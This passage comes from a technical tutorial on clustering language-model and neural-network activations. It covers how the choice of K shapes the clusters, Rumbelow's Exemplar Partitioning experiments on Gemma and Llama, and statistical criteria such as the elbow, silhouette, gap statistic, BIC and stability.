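| 6 | Two pairs, four single items | 0.4 | 0.19 | 0.63 |
| 7 | One pair, six single items | 0.2 | 0.09 | 0.36 |
| 8 | Eight single items | 0 | 0 | 0 |

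The clustering at K = 2 scores only 0.36 against the pairs, although it never puts an animal with a plant or separates two birds. The vectors contain both a grouping into animals and plants and a grouping into birds, fish, trees and flowers, and K determines which one the clustering finds. An analyst whose labels matched one grouping would call the clustering at the other K poor.

At K = 3, the clusters mix two levels. K-means can keep the animals together and split the plants, or keep the plants together and split the animals. Both results have the same objective value of 1.6, so which one it returns depends on the starting centroids. Someone who saw only the clusters *animals*, *trees* and *flowers* might wrongly conclude that the network distinguishes trees from flowers but not birds from fish.

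As the number of clusters rises from one to eight, the clustering error falls by 2.4, then twice by 0.8, then four times by 0.2. These drops equal the eigenvalues from the last section. After centring, K centroids span at most K − 1 directions, so K clusters can never lower the error by more than the sum of the K − 1 largest eigenvalues. The eight items reach this limit because they are so regular, but real vectors usually fall short of it.

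### Where the next cluster goes

Splitting a cluster into parts of *n*₁ and *n*₂ vectors, with centroids a distance *D* apart, lowers the cost by

*n*₁*n*₂ / (*n*₁ + *n*₂) × *D*²

For the animals and plants, *D*² is 1.2 and the formula gives (4 × 4 / 8) × 1.2 = 2.4.

The first factor favours large, even splits. Suppose one cluster consists of two groups of 500 vectors that barely differ (*D*² = 0.1), and another consists of 1,000 vectors plus 10 that lie far from them (*D*² = 1.2). Splitting the first cluster lowers the cost by 25, while separating the 10 distant vectors lowers it by only 12, so an extra cluster goes to the two groups that are hard to tell apart. Raising K therefore does not necessarily reveal groups in order of how distinct they are. In a language model's activations, common words and punctuation may be divided several times before a rare but sharply different group gets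 a cluster.

Some of the difference between clusterings at two values of K can come from the random starts of k-means rather than from K. In *An Introduction to Statistical Learning*, James, Witten and colleagues (2013) ran k-means six times on 150 simulated points, with K = 3 and a different random start each time. Four runs reached the lowest value of the k-means objective, 235.8, and the other two stopped at 310.9 and 320.9. If an analyst runs k-means once at K = 50 and once at K = 60, a group that appears only in the second run may be there because that run had a better start. The textbook recommends running k-means several times and keeping the clustering with the lowest objective, and a comparison across K needs this at every K.

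### A distance threshold instead of K

Exemplar Partitioning, Rumbelow's method of clustering a stream of activations, takes a distance threshold instead of K. An activation joins the region of the nearest exemplar if it lies within the threshold and otherwise starts a new region, so the threshold determines K. Rumbelow sets the threshold at a chosen percentile of the distances (1 minus the cosine) between pairs of activations in a calibration sample. At the 10th percentile, a tenth of the pairs lie closer together than the threshold. The method stops when a whole batch (16,384 activations in the larger runs) produces no new region, and K is the number of exemplars at that point.

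The method never moves an exemplar after storing it. Rumbelow found that when she let each region's reference point follow the average of its members, some regions drifted towards the overall average and absorbed most of the stream.

For the eight items, the distances after centring are 0.33 within a pair, 0.83 between pairs in the same half and 1.5 between an animal and a plant. A threshold at the 10th percentile of the 28 distances (0.33) gives four regions, and one at the 30th percentile (0.83) gives two. No threshold gives three, so this method cannot produce the lopsided result that k-means returns at K = 3.

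The threshold in Exemplar Partitioning also doesn't depend on the size of a group. Ten vectors that lie far from everything else get their own region no matter how many vectors there are elsewhere, and so does a single stray activation. A k-means clustering and an Exemplar Partitioning dictionary with the same K can therefore differ a good deal, because k-means divides common activations among several clusters, while the threshold puts unusual ones in their own regions.

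The same percentile gives very different values of K across layers and models. Rumbelow built dictionaries from the Pile, a public collection of text, at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B and at layer 20 of its instruction-tuned version.

| Percentile | K at layer 12, base model | K at layer 20, tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 203 | – |
| 8 | 325 | 226 |
| 4 | 1,193 | 686 |
| 2 | 5,129 | 2,037 |
| 1 | 20,295 | 5,796 |
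| 0.5 | – | 18,674 |

Halving the percentile multiplies K by about four in the first case and about three in the second. At the 1st percentile, the base model's layer has 3.5 times as many regions as the other layer. The two cases differ in both layer and tuning, so the table can't show which one causes the difference.

K also depends on the text. With a threshold calibrated on the Pile and held fixed, activations at layer 12 formed 73 regions for chat, 62 for mathematics and 42 for code. At layer 20, chat had 89 and code still had 42. Rumbelow cautions that these numbers may reflect only how many regions the model uses at that threshold, not how complicated each kind of text is. The stopping rule could also affect them, because a batch of short texts contains fewer activations and is more likely to add no new regions.

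Rumbelow tested whether finer clusterings are less repeatable by building dictionaries from the same data in five different orders and matching each region with its counterpart in the other four. The average cosine between matched regions rose slightly with the number of regions, from about 0.70 with some 300 regions to 0.71 with 1,200 and 0.73 with 4,900. Finer dictionaries are therefore no less stable on this measure, but it probably overstates their stability, because each region has more close candidates to match when there are more regions. Within every dictionary, regions with many tightly grouped members reappeared most reliably.

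### Comparing clusterings with different K

The effect of K on purity makes it harder to compare two networks by their clusters. Rumbelow clustered the final-token activations of 1,176 harmful and 1,176 harmless prompts in Gemma 2 2B and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, before and after instruction tuning. She then measured the share of harmful prompts that fell in regions with no harmless ones. Like purity, this share should rise with K whatever the network has learned. Across the 116 layers of the four models, it correlated with K at 0.78.

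Instruction tuning raised the share of harmful prompts in wholly harmful regions, possibly just by raising K. To check, she compared layers with similar numbers of regions. In Gemma, the share was 23% for a base-model layer with 49 regions and 54% for a tuned-model layer with 57. In Llama, it was 38% for a base-model layer with 59 regions and 87% for a tuned-model layer with 65. The few extra regions can't explain gaps this large, but the matched layers are at different depths, which might account for part of the difference.

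Two clusterings with the same K can still allocate their clusters differently across the data. At the layers where each tuned model best separated harmful from harmless prompts, Gemma had 162 regions and Llama had 161. In Gemma, 37 regions contained only harmful prompts and 119 contained only harmless ones, while in Llama the counts were 91 and 68. Llama's harmful prompts were therefore spread over more than twice as many regions as Gemma's.

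### An experiment with colour words

To see what a finer threshold separates, Rumbelow wrote 300 prompts of the form "{n} ({c1}) {c2}", such as "40 (blue) red". *n* is a number from 0 to 99, and *c1* and *c2* are two different colours out of red, blue and yellow. There are 50 prompts for each of the six ordered pairs of colours. She clustered the last-token activations at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B.

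| K | ARI against final colour | ARI against colour pair | Percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.000 | 0.567 | 40 |
| 5 | 0.725 | 0.821 | 22 |
| 7 | 0.558 | 0.988 | 18 |
| 9 | 0.529 | 0.952 | 16 |
| 29 | 0.213 | 0.463 | 10 |

With three regions, the clustering matches the final colour exactly. This is expected because the last token is the final colour, while the colour in brackets can affect that token's activation only through the network's processing of the context. With seven regions, the clustering matches the colour pairs almost exactly, and with 29 it matches neither grouping.

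The lower scores in the first three rows reflect differences in how finely the prompts are divided, not partial failures. A perfect division into three final colours scores 0.567 against the six pairs because each region contains two whole pairs. A perfect division into six pairs would score the same against the final colours for the same reason, and the seven regions come close at 0.558. The seven regions score 0.988 against the pairs, which is what six perfect regions would score if three prompts were split off from one of them. The five regions score exactly what they would if one final colour stayed whole and the other two were each divided by the colour in brackets. That division would mix levels in the same way as the eight items at K = 3.

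The 29 regions are most likely pure but too small, so the low ARI in that row probably doesn't indicate a collapse. If every region contains only one colour pair, an ARI of 0.463 against the pairs implies 0.213 against the final colours, which matches the table. Apart from the colours, only the number varies in the prompts, so it presumably accounts for the extra divisions. A low ARI at high K can mean that a clustering mixes the groups or that it splits them finely, and measuring purity would distinguish the two.

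In a second version with 200 prompts, a coarse threshold gave two regions, red and blue. A finer threshold split each of these in two, giving "(blue) red" and "(yellow) red" within red, and "(red) blue" and "(yellow) blue" within blue. Although half of the prompts contained yellow, it never had a region of its own and appeared only as a division within the other two colors.

With three regions, an activation's distances to the three exemplars still identified the colour in brackets. The nearest exemplar was always that of the final colour, the second nearest that of the colour in brackets, and the farthest that of the absent colour. Sorting each activation into a single region discards this information.

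### Attributes shared across groups

Rumbelow explains these results by treating an activation as a weighted sum of attributes. Two activations are close when they share the attributes with the most weight. At a colour word, the colour might have the largest weight, followed by the language of the sentence and then the word's grammatical role. A coarse clustering then has one region per colour, with French and English together. A finer clustering divides each colour by language, and a still finer one divides those regions by role. With ten colours, two languages and five roles, K goes from 10 to 20 to 100. No value of K produces a single cluster that contains all the French activations and nothing else.

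For example, suppose the first attribute puts a vector at 2 or −2 on one axis and the second puts it at 1 or −1 on another, giving four equal groups at (±2, ±1). Only a clustering with K = 2 could match the second attribute, because that attribute has two values. But at K = 2, k-means divides the vectors by the first attribute, because this leaves each vector at a squared distance of 1 from its cluster center, while dividing by the second leaves a squared distance of 4. When K is large enough for k-means to divide by the second attribute, the first has already separated the vectors, so the clusters are combinations of the two.

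The scores fall with each heavier attribute added. In this example, with many vectors, the four clusters found at K = 4 have an ARI of 0.5 against the second attribute. With two heavier attributes of the same kind, the first clustering to separate the weak one fully has eight clusters and an ARI of 0.25. With three, it has sixteen clusters and an ARI of 0.125. An analyst who tried every K while looking for language would see low scores throughout and might wrongly conclude that the network doesn't represent it.

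An additive decomposition avoids needing a separate cluster for every combination. If an activation is the sum of a colour direction, a language direction and a role direction, then 10 colours, 2 languages and 5 roles need only 10 + 2 + 5 = 17 directions to describe all 100 combinations, and the same French direction is used with every colour. A sparse autoencoder looks for this kind of description, although its dictionary entries can also split into combinations as the dictionary grows.

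The fine clusters still contain the shared attribute indirectly. If activations really are sums, the centroid for French *red* minus the centroid for English *red* equals the same difference for *blue*, and averaging many such differences gives the language direction. But to know which clusters to pair, the analyst must already suspect that language matters. To avoid this, Rumbelow proposes subtracting a region's nearest neighbours from its exemplar or average and seeing which words the remainder points to, though she leaves this for future work. This method would also address a related problem with labels. A region labelled by what its members most obviously share will get the label *red* at any K, even when grammar separates it from the region next to it.

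The lack of a shared cluster can also be accurate, because a network might represent French colour words and French verbs in unrelated ways, with no common French attribute to find. Clustering then gives separate clusters for each combination of language and word type, just as it does when it misses a common attribute that exists.

### Why clusterings at different K need not nest

So far the finer clusters have mostly been subdivisions of the coarser ones. K-means doesn't guarantee this, because each run places all its centroids from scratch. James and colleagues give the example of a group of people split evenly between men and women, and also evenly among Americans, Japanese and French. The best division into two groups might be by gender, and the best division into three by nationality.

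For example, the three nationalities could be at the corners of an equilateral triangle, each at distance 1 from its centre, with men and women at +0.77 and −0.77 on a separate axis. Nationality then contributes 1 to each person's squared distance from the overall average, and gender contributes about 0.6.

| Clusters | K | Cost per person |
|---|---|---|
| Men, women | 2 | 1.0 |
| One nationality, the other two together | 2 | 1.1 |
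| Three nationalities | 3 | 0.6 |
| One gender whole, the other divided into one nationality and the remaining two | 3 | 0.75 |

The best two clusters are the two genders, and the best three are the three nationalities. Each nationality includes both genders, so a tree, which gets its three clusters by splitting one of its two, can't contain both groupings. The clustering error is 25% higher than necessary at K = 3 if the tree contains the genders, and 10% higher than necessary at K = 2 if it contains the nationalities.

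Whether the tree is built by merging or splitting determines which grouping it contains. Merging starts from single people and joins the closest first. Men and women of the same nationality are closer to each other than people of the same gender but different nationalities, so this tree contains the three nationalities at K = 3 and never the two genders. Splitting starts from everyone and divides by k-means, which separates the genders first and never produces the three nationalities.

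The example also shows that clusters don't always follow the attribute with the most weight first. Nationality has more weight than gender, but two clusters can capture only half of a three-way difference. At K = 2, the best clustering therefore splits by gender, which contributes 0.6, because a split by nationality would capture only 0.5. If gender's contribution fell below 0.5, the best clustering would not match gender at any K.

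Theorists have worked out how much a tree can increase the loss in the worst case. Arutyunova and Röglin (2022), in *The Price of Hierarchical Clustering*, define the price of hierarchy as the smallest factor α such that every data set has a tree whose clustering at each K has a loss at most α times that of the best clustering with the same K. They measure loss by the worst cluster rather than by a sum over all vectors. If the loss is the largest distance between two members of a cluster, the price is exactly 3 + 2√2 (about 5.83). If it is the largest distance from a member chosen as the cluster's centre to any other member, the price is exactly 4. *The Art of Being Difficult* (2026) uses a search procedure called Co-FunSearch to construct difficult data sets for k-median, which resembles k-means but sums distances without squaring them.

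These bounds are for data designed to make trees perform badly. For k-means, Arutyunova and Röglin cite a general guarantee with a factor of 576 or more, which is too loose to be useful in practice. They also cite a more helpful result for Ward's method, which repeatedly merges the two clusters whose union raises the k-means objective least. When the best clusters are well separated, Ward's method gives an objective at most twice the optimum. The clusters in a language model's activations may not be separated well enough for that result to apply.

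Clusterings can also fail to nest because the data has no groups. K-means would cut the circle of months, for example, into two arcs of six months or three arcs of four. A six-month arc can't be made up of whole four-month arcs, so at least one of the four-month arcs always overlaps both six-month arcs. If separate runs at different K nest closely, as they would for the eight items, that is mild evidence of a real hierarchy. A tree built by merging or splitting clusters provides no such evidence, because the method forces its levels to nest.

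### A tree of clusters in a language model

One researcher combined the two approaches on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a language model from Alibaba, using 50,000 documents from the Pile. These gave nearly 25 million activations at layer 20. The researcher used ordinary k-means to sort a centred and normalised sample of a million activations into 64 clusters, then split every cluster in two with k-means (K = 2). Repeating the split for a total of five rounds gave 2,048 clusters at the bottom level. The researcher then assigned all the activations to the nearest of these.

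The first 64 clusters include adjectives, verbs, nouns, place names, biomedical terms and drug codes. A language-model judge rated them almost as coherent as the 2,048 clusters below them in the tree. The nouns divide sensibly. Their first split separates physical things from social and abstract ones, and the next divides the physical things into objects and spaces, and the social and abstract ones into concepts and groups. The verbs do not divide in this way, as their first split leaves *is*, *was*, *are* and *be* on both sides.

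The design makes some bad splits likely. Each of the 64 clusters is divided into exactly 32 of the final 2,048, regardless of its size or variety, whereas a single run with K = 2,048 could place more clusters where they lowered the k-means objective most. K-means with K = 2 also splits any cluster in two, whatever its structure. If a cluster contains three equal groups, the first split has to keep two together or cut through one, and if it contains a continuous range, the cut can fall anywhere. An early mistake persists because later splits only subdivide the existing clusters.

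One of the first 64 clusters has several descendants at the bottom of the hierarchy that all match the word *in*. One matches it after a verb, one in medical text, and one at the start of a sentence. Clustering the stored embeddings could not have separated these uses, because the embedding table has only one row for *in*.

When *in* appears in several clusters, this is treated as a discovery about how the word is used, but when *is* and *was* do, it is treated as a failed split. The geometry may be the same in both cases. The verbs might have been divided by something in the surrounding text, such as subject matter, which wouldn't be visible in a list of each cluster's words. A fair test would compare the contexts in the two verb clusters, and would include randomly chosen splits as well as the ones that looked interesting.

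## How should the number of clusters be chosen?

Without labels, an analyst has to choose K using only the vectors. Choosing the K with the lowest clustering error doesn't work, because the error keeps falling as K grows, until every vector has its own cluster. Statisticians have proposed many other criteria, but each assumes something about what a cluster is, so two criteria can give different values of K for the same data.

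### The elbow

The best-known method is to plot the clustering error against the number of clusters, K, and look for a bend, or elbow. The error should fall steeply while new clusters separate real groups, and slowly once they only split those groups. Tibshirani and Walther (2005) describe this rule as statistical folklore.

The cost curve of the eight animals and plants (4.8, 2.4, 1.6, 0.8, 0.6, 0.4, 0.2, 0) has two bends. At K = 2 the drop per extra cluster shrinks from 2.4 to 0.8, and at K = 4 it shrinks from 0.8 to 0.2. The first bend is sharper if one subtracts the drops (1.6 against 0.6), and the second is sharper if one divides them (3 against 4). Schubert (2022), in *Stop using the elbow criterion for k-means*, lists several formulas for finding the elbow automatically, including one that divides:

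bend(K) = (cost(K − 1) − cost(K)) / (cost(K) − cost(K + 1)) − 1

Dividing gives 2 at K = 2, 0 at K = 3 and 3 at K = 4. So the analyst gets animals and plants (K = 2) by subtracting and the four pairs (K = 4) by dividing, and the data give no reason to prefer either.

Data without groups also produces a bend. If points lie evenly along a line, the best K clusters are K equal segments, and the total squared distance to the cluster centers is 1/K² of its value at K = 1, which gives 1, 0.25, 0.11 and 0.06 for K = 1 to 4. The formula gives 4.4 at K = 2, a sharper bend than either of the real ones above. Schubert ran eight elbow detectors on simulated data with 25 clusters, and their estimates ranged from 3 to 38. All eight also failed on uniformly scattered points.

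Schubert recommends other criteria, one of which is the variance ratio from the 1970s. For *n* vectors, it divides the cost removed per extra cluster by the cost that remains per leftover vector:

VRC(K) = [(cost(1) − cost(K)) / (K − 1)] / [cost(K) / (*n* − K)]

For the eight items, this score is 6.0 at K = 2, 5.0 at K = 3 and 6.7 at K = 4. The four pairs score highest, but only narrowly.

### The silhouette score

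The silhouette score measures how much closer each vector is to its own cluster than to the next one. If *a* is a vector's average distance to the other members of its cluster, and *b* is its average distance to the members of the nearest other cluster, its silhouette is

*s* = (*b* − *a*) / max(*a*, *b*)

A value near 1 means the vector is far from any other cluster, and a negative value means it is closer to another cluster than to its own. A vector alone in its cluster scores 0 by convention. The analyst averages *s* over all vectors and picks the K with the highest average.

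With 1 minus the cosine as the distance, the robin has *a* = 0.4 and *b* = 0.9 at K = 2, which gives a score of 0.56. At K = 4 it has *a* = 0.2 and *b* = 0.5, which gives 0.60. The other seven items have the same scores by symmetry, so K = 4 scores highest. The lopsided clustering at K = 3 averages 0.58, which is also higher than the score for the split into animals and plants at K = 2. Small changes in similarity can change this ranking. If the similarity within pairs were 0.75 instead of 0.8, K = 2 would score highest, with 0.54 compared with 0.50 for K = 4.

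The silhouette assumes that clusters have space between them. On Schubert's 25 simulated clusters, it was highest at K = 21, where the clusters that touched were still merged. It also takes a lot of computation because it uses the distance between every pair of points, and a million activations form about 500 billion pairs. Analysts can reduce the computation by using a sample or by replacing the average distances with distances to centroids.

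Lowe, Haurum and colleagues (2023), in *Zero-shot Clustering of Embeddings with Self-Supervised Learnt Encoders*, tested the silhouette on image networks trained in six ways, most of them without labels. They used five methods to cluster the networks' embeddings of ten image collections. They computed the silhouette after reducing the embeddings to fewer dimensions, typically with UMAP, a method designed to keep near neighbours together. They then compared it with adjusted mutual information, which measures agreement with labels and corrects for chance, as the ARI does. The correlation was 0.65 for one network design and 0.70 for the other. It was weaker for collections with very fine categories and for images unlike the training data.

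In *An Empirical Study into Clustering of Unseen Datasets with Self-Supervised Encoders*, the same group (Lowe, Haurum and colleagues, 2024) repeated the test on 26 collections. They again found a strong correlation, especially when they measured the silhouette after UMAP.

The 2023 correlation supports choosing K by silhouette less than it may seem to, because it pools different image collections, networks and clustering methods, and k-means was always given the true number of classes. Silhouette and agreement with labels are both higher on easy collections than on hard ones, which produces a correlation even if the silhouette is no higher for a good K than for a bad one within a single collection. A direct test would vary K on each collection and check whether the two measures peak at the same value.

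The 2024 study tested agglomerative clustering with settings tuned only on ImageNet, the dataset the networks were trained on. The method had to determine the number of clusters on every other dataset, and it did about as well as k-means, which was given the number. An analyst who has labels for some of the data could therefore tune a threshold on that part and apply it to the rest.

### The gap statistic

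Tibshirani, Walther and Hastie (2001), in *Estimating the number of clusters in a data set*, proposed comparing the cost with the cost of clustering data that has no groups. The analyst generates *B* such reference sets, clusters each one at every K, and computes

Gap(K) = (average of log cost\*(K)) − log cost(K)

where cost\* is the cost on a reference set. The estimate is the smallest K for which Gap(K) is at least Gap(K + 1) − *s*(K + 1). The allowance *s* is the standard deviation of log cost\* across the reference sets, multiplied by √(1 + 1/*B*). Unlike the silhouette, the gap statistic can return K = 1.

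A simple reference for the eight items is eight vectors that are all equally far apart, as unstructured vectors roughly are in a space with many dimensions. If the reference's total cost is also 4.8, its cost falls by 0.69 with each extra cluster. The gap is then 0, 0.54, 0.76 and 1.23 for K from 1 to 4, and stays at 1.23 up to K = 7. The rule returns K = 4, but an analyst would learn nothing about animals and plants from that number alone.

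Mohajer, Englmeier and Schmid (2011), in *A comparison of Gap statistic definitions with and without logarithm function*, show two ways the gap statistic can fail. They simulated two well-separated clouds with 1,530 points in total and varied the split between them. The gap statistic found two clusters when the larger cloud had up to four times as many points as the smaller, but only one when it had eight or sixteen times as many. In another simulation, one cluster was compact and the other was spread over 100 dimensions. The gap rose at every K, so no K met the condition. Leaving out the logarithm solved the second problem but made the first worse, because the method then found both clouds only when the larger had less than twice as many points as the smaller. Language-model activations have thousands of dimensions and groups of very unequal size, so clustering them is probably prone to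 both failures.

The result also depends on how the analyst generates the reference data. Analysts commonly draw points uniformly, but they can also shuffle each entry separately across the vectors. Shuffling removes correlations as well as groups. For example, the data might be a single Gaussian cloud in two dimensions, with a correlation of 0.9 between the two entries. K-means with K = 2 cuts the cloud across its long axis, which reduces the sum of squared distances to the cluster centers by 60%. On the shuffled data, the reduction is only 32%. The gap therefore rises from 0 at K = 1 to 0.55 at K = 2, and the rule rejects K = 1 although the data is one cloud. Drawing the reference vectors from a Gaussian with the same covariances as the data avoids this error.

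### Penalised likelihood

The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) treats the clusters as a statistical model and charges for each parameter:

BIC = *p* ln *n* − 2 ln *L*

Here *n* is the number of vectors, *p* the number of parameters and *L* the probability of the data under the best-fitting model. Lower is better. For k-means, the matching model makes every cluster a round Gaussian cloud of the same width. With *d* entries per vector, and ignoring differences in cluster size, the formula becomes

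BIC(K) ≈ *nd* ln cost(K) + K*d* ln *n* + constant

Adding a centroid lowers the BIC if the natural log of the squared error falls by more than (ln *n*)/*n*, where *n* is the number of vectors. This requires the error to fall by about 0.7% with 1,000 vectors, but only 0.0014% with a million. Such a low threshold works if the groups are round and equally wide, because splitting a round cloud in many dimensions reduces the error very little. If a group is elongated, minimizing the BIC splits it among several centroids, and the number of centroids grows with the amount of data. The chosen K is then the number of round clouds needed to approximate the data, which can be far larger than the number of groups.

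The details of the formula also affect the number chosen. According to Schubert, the original version of X-means, a program that applies BIC to k-means, seems to contain an error. With up to 100 clusters allowed, it returned 100 for the data set with 25 clusters. The corrected formula returned 25 for that data set and 1 for both data sets without clusters.

### Stability under resampling

Another approach is to keep the K at which the clusters come out the same each time. von Luxburg (2010), in *Clustering stability*, describes the usual procedure. The analyst draws *B* random subsamples, clusters each with the same K, and averages the distance between every two results:

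Instability(K) = (1/*B*²) Σ *d*(*Cᵢ*, *Cⱼ*)

One choice for *d* is the fraction of vectors that the two clusterings put in different clusters, after matching the cluster labels as well as possible. The subsamples must be large enough to preserve the groups but small enough that the results don't agree trivially.

If k-means always finds a best clustering of the eight items and breaks ties at random, the instability is 0 at K = 2 and K = 4, where there is only one best clustering. At K = 3 two clusterings tie, so half of all comparisons are between different clusterings. These disagree on half the items, which gives an instability of 0.25. At K = 5, 6 and 7 the instability is 0.19 or 0.25. Instability is therefore lowest for the two real groupings, at K = 2 and K = 4, and higher for the lopsided one at K = 3. *Resampling Method For Unsupervised Estimation Of Cluster Validity* likewise uses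 local maxima of stability, which can occur at more than one K.

This works only because the example is symmetric. If trees and flowers were slightly less similar to each other than birds and fish are, K = 3 would always keep the animals together and split the plants, making it perfectly stable. Von Luxburg reports a theorem that, with enough data, a version of k-means that always minimizes its objective is stable at any K with a single best clustering, whether or not that K is correct. Real data is rarely symmetric, so almost every K would look stable.

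Stability is still informative in smaller samples and with ordinary k-means. When K is too large, some boundary has to cut through a dense group, and a small shift in that boundary moves many vectors into a different cluster. Random starts also help reveal this, because with two well-separated groups and K = 3, k-means splits one group in about half of the runs and the other in the rest. Stability is therefore better at detecting a K that is too large than one that is too small. Instability also rises with K on data without any groups, so the analyst should divide it by the instability of a reference set, although in von Luxburg's experience this often makes no difference.

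### Kleinberg's impossibility theorem

There is a formal reason not to expect a perfect criterion. Kleinberg (2002), in *An Impossibility Theorem for Clustering*, considered methods that take the distances between items and return one grouping. He proved that no such method can have all of these properties:

- Scale invariance: multiplying every distance by the same number leaves the clusters unchanged.
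- Richness: for any grouping of the items, some set of distances produces it.
- Consistency: shrinking distances inside clusters and stretching distances between them leaves the clusters unchanged.

The three conditions conflict. Richness requires that some set of distances put every item in its own cluster. All of those distances lie between clusters, so consistency requires the items to stay separate if any of the distances grow. The items must therefore be separate whenever every distance between them exceeds the largest distance in that set. Richness also requires that some other set of distances split the items into two halves. Multiplying all of these distances by a large enough number makes each of them exceed that same largest distance. The method must then return single items, but scale invariance requires it to still return two halves.

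Every practical method gives up richness, scale invariance or consistency. Fixing K gives up richness, because the method can return only groupings with K clusters. A fixed distance threshold gives up scale invariance. A threshold set relative to the data, such as half the largest distance, gives up consistency. In the eight-item example, the distances are 0.2 within pairs, 0.5 between pairs in the same half and 0.9 between animals and plants. Merging items closer than 0.45, half the largest distance, gives the four pairs. If the animals and plants move apart to a distance of 1.2, the threshold becomes 0.6 and the same rule gives the two halves. This change violates consistency, but it seems reasonable because the broad split has become more prominent.

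The theorem therefore has less bearing on hierarchies than on single groupings. A tree for the eight items forms the pairs at 0.2 and the halves at 0.5 both before and after the move, and only the height of the last merge changes. The tree contains both groupings, but an analyst who needs a single grouping must still choose where to cut it. Some pairs of groupings, such as the genders and nationalities of the last section, do not fit in one tree.

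### Different purposes need different counts

An analyst can also choose the K that works best for a particular task, rather than look for the right K in the vectors, as with all the criteria so far. Rumbelow built Exemplar Partitioning dictionaries at several distance thresholds and scored them on three tasks.

The first task is detecting concepts in text, using the AxBench benchmark, which has 500 concepts such as "biographical information about a person". For each concept, Rumbelow used 144 labelled texts to find the region that best separates texts with the concept from texts without it, then tested that region on 72 other texts. A text's score is the highest cosine between any of its tokens and the region's representative direction, which is either the average of its members or its exemplar. The table gives the chance that a text with the concept scores higher than one without it, for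 layer 20 of the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 2B.

| K | Score with region averages | Score with exemplars |
|---|---|---|
| 226 | 0.889 | 0.866 |
| 686 | 0.919 | 0.864 |
| 2,037 | 0.915 | 0.842 |
| 5,796 | 0.937 | 0.832 |
| 18,674 | 0.930 | 0.914 |

With region averages, K = 5,796 scores best, but each row comes from a single dictionary, and the small dip at K = 2,037 suggests that differences of this size may be noise. With exemplars, K = 5,796 scores worst and K = 18,674 scores best. The best K thus depends on how the analyst uses the clusters, even within one task. A sparse autoencoder with 16,384 entries scored 0.911 under the same selection rule, slightly less than 686 region averages did.

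The other two tasks used layer 12 of the base model. In one, a linear classifier used the fraction of a text's tokens in each region to predict labels such as the writer's profession or the sentiment of a review. Rumbelow reported its accuracy relative to that of a classifier that used the activations directly. In the other, she compared regions with the entries of a sparse autoencoder. She listed up to 100 of the highest-scoring tokens for each and called a match strong if the two lists overlapped by more than half.

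| K | Relative accuracy of the classifier | Regions with a strong SAE match | SAE entries with a strong region match |
|---|---|---|---|
| 203 | 82% | 19.7% | 0.28% |
| 1,193 | 85% | 13.4% | 1.1% |
| 5,129 | 89% | 11.5% | 3.3% |
| 20,295 | 90.5% | 10.9% | 6.7% |

The classifier improves with K partly because it has more inputs. At K = 20,295 it has about nine times as many inputs as there are values in the activations. When Rumbelow restricted it to the single most useful region, its accuracy rose only from 64.1% at K = 203 to 66.1% at K = 5,129. A large K is therefore useful for combining many clusters, but does little for finding one cluster per label.

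The two columns on SAE matches report the same comparison as a share and as a count. As K increases, the share of regions with a match falls by almost half, while the number with a match grows from about 40 to about 2,200. The smallest K in the table is the best choice for making a typical cluster resemble an SAE entry, and the largest is best for recovering as many SAE entries as possible.

### Discarding unstable clusters

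A single K can also give a mixture of reliable and unreliable clusters. Rumbelow therefore scores each region separately, with a statistic that needs only one dictionary:

*D* = log₁₀(*m* *c*²)

where *m* is the number of members and *c* is their coherence, the length of the average of their unit vectors. Coherence is 1 if all members point the same way. If *m* vectors pointed in random directions, *m* *c*² would be about 1 and *D* about 0, so *D* measures how far the members agree beyond chance. A region of 1,000 members with coherence 0.5 has *D* = 2.4, and a region of 10 with coherence 0.9 has *D* = 0.9.

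She tested the statistic *D* on the layer 12 base-model dictionaries from the last section that were trained on the same data in five different orders. The rank correlation between *D* and a region's average cosine with its counterparts was 0.67 with about 300 regions, 0.69 with 1,200 and 0.68 with 4,900. The fifth of regions with the highest *D* had average cosines of 0.80 to 0.83, compared with 0.59 to 0.62 for the fifth with the lowest *D*.

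An analyst can therefore choose a fine clustering and drop its unstable part, instead of looking for a K at which everything is stable. The top fifth of the finest dictionary contains almost 1,000 regions with an average cosine of 0.83, while the coarsest dictionary has only about 300 regions in total, with an average of 0.70.

However, most of *D*'s predictive power comes from region size. Member count alone correlates with stability at 0.62 to 0.65, and coherence alone at 0.30 to 0.43. Discarding regions with low *D* mostly discards small ones, including rare groups that the network may distinguish. *D* also only ranks regions. It doesn't give the probability that a region will reappear, and the network doesn't necessarily use a direction that does.

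### Reporting K

Because the criteria disagree, an analyst who tries several can usually find one that supports the K with the most appealing clusters. Analysts can guard against this by stating their criterion and purpose before looking at the clusters. A report should show results across a wide range of K, for example by repeatedly doubling it from 25 to 3,200, with several random starts and several subsamples at each value. Different starts on the same vectors show how reliable the algorithm is, and different subsamples show whether the clusters depend on the particular text.

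The report also needs a null, meaning the same analysis on data without groups, and the null vectors must be prepared in the same way as the real ones. For example, K-means with K = 4 on the circle of months leaves only 17% of the variance within its four arcs. It leaves about 36% within clusters on a Gaussian cloud with the same covariances, which makes the months look clustered. But rescaling the null vectors to length 1, as is usual for directions, puts them on a circle too. The figure then falls to 19%, and most of the apparent evidence for clusters disappears.

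The report should give the range of K over which each group it discusses appears. Among the eight items, the animals are a cluster at K = 2 and in half of the best clusterings at K = 3. The two birds are a cluster in half of the best clusterings at K = 3, in the only one at K = 4, in three quarters at K = 5, in half at K = 6 and in a quarter at K = 7. These ranges show two levels of grouping, which no single value of K would show.

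## Do clusters recover groups that the experimenter built in?

An experimenter who builds groups into the data knows in advance how many there are and what belongs to each. Elman built in groups by generating sentences from word classes, and Rumbelow did so with her colour prompts. Built-in groups give a cleaner test than human labels, because people may sort things by differences that don't help a network do its training task.

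If the experimenter builds groups into the training data and the clusters don't match them, the network may not have learned the groups, or the clustering may have missed them. Building the groups directly into artificial vectors rules out the first cause, but then the test doesn't involve a network trained on the groups.

Success on planted groups also doesn't guarantee success on natural data. Planted groups are usually few, well separated and similar in size, and experimenters tend to plant the kind of structure their method is designed to find. Groups in real text overlap and differ enormously in size. Because planted groups are easier to find, a method that misses them probably can't be trusted on natural ones.

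### Numbers of objects

In an early example, *A Number Sense as an Emergent Property of the Manipulating Brain* (Kondapaneni and Perona, 2021) trained a small network on pairs of artificial images of scattered squares. Between the two images, one square was added or removed, or all the squares were shaken into new positions. The network learned to name the action. It was never given the number of squares, and no training image had more than three.

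The network turned each image into a vector with two entries. Kondapaneni and Perona computed these vectors for new images with 0 to 30 squares and clustered them with HDBSCAN. With a minimum cluster size of 70, each number from 0 to 6 had its own cluster, while larger numbers shared clusters.

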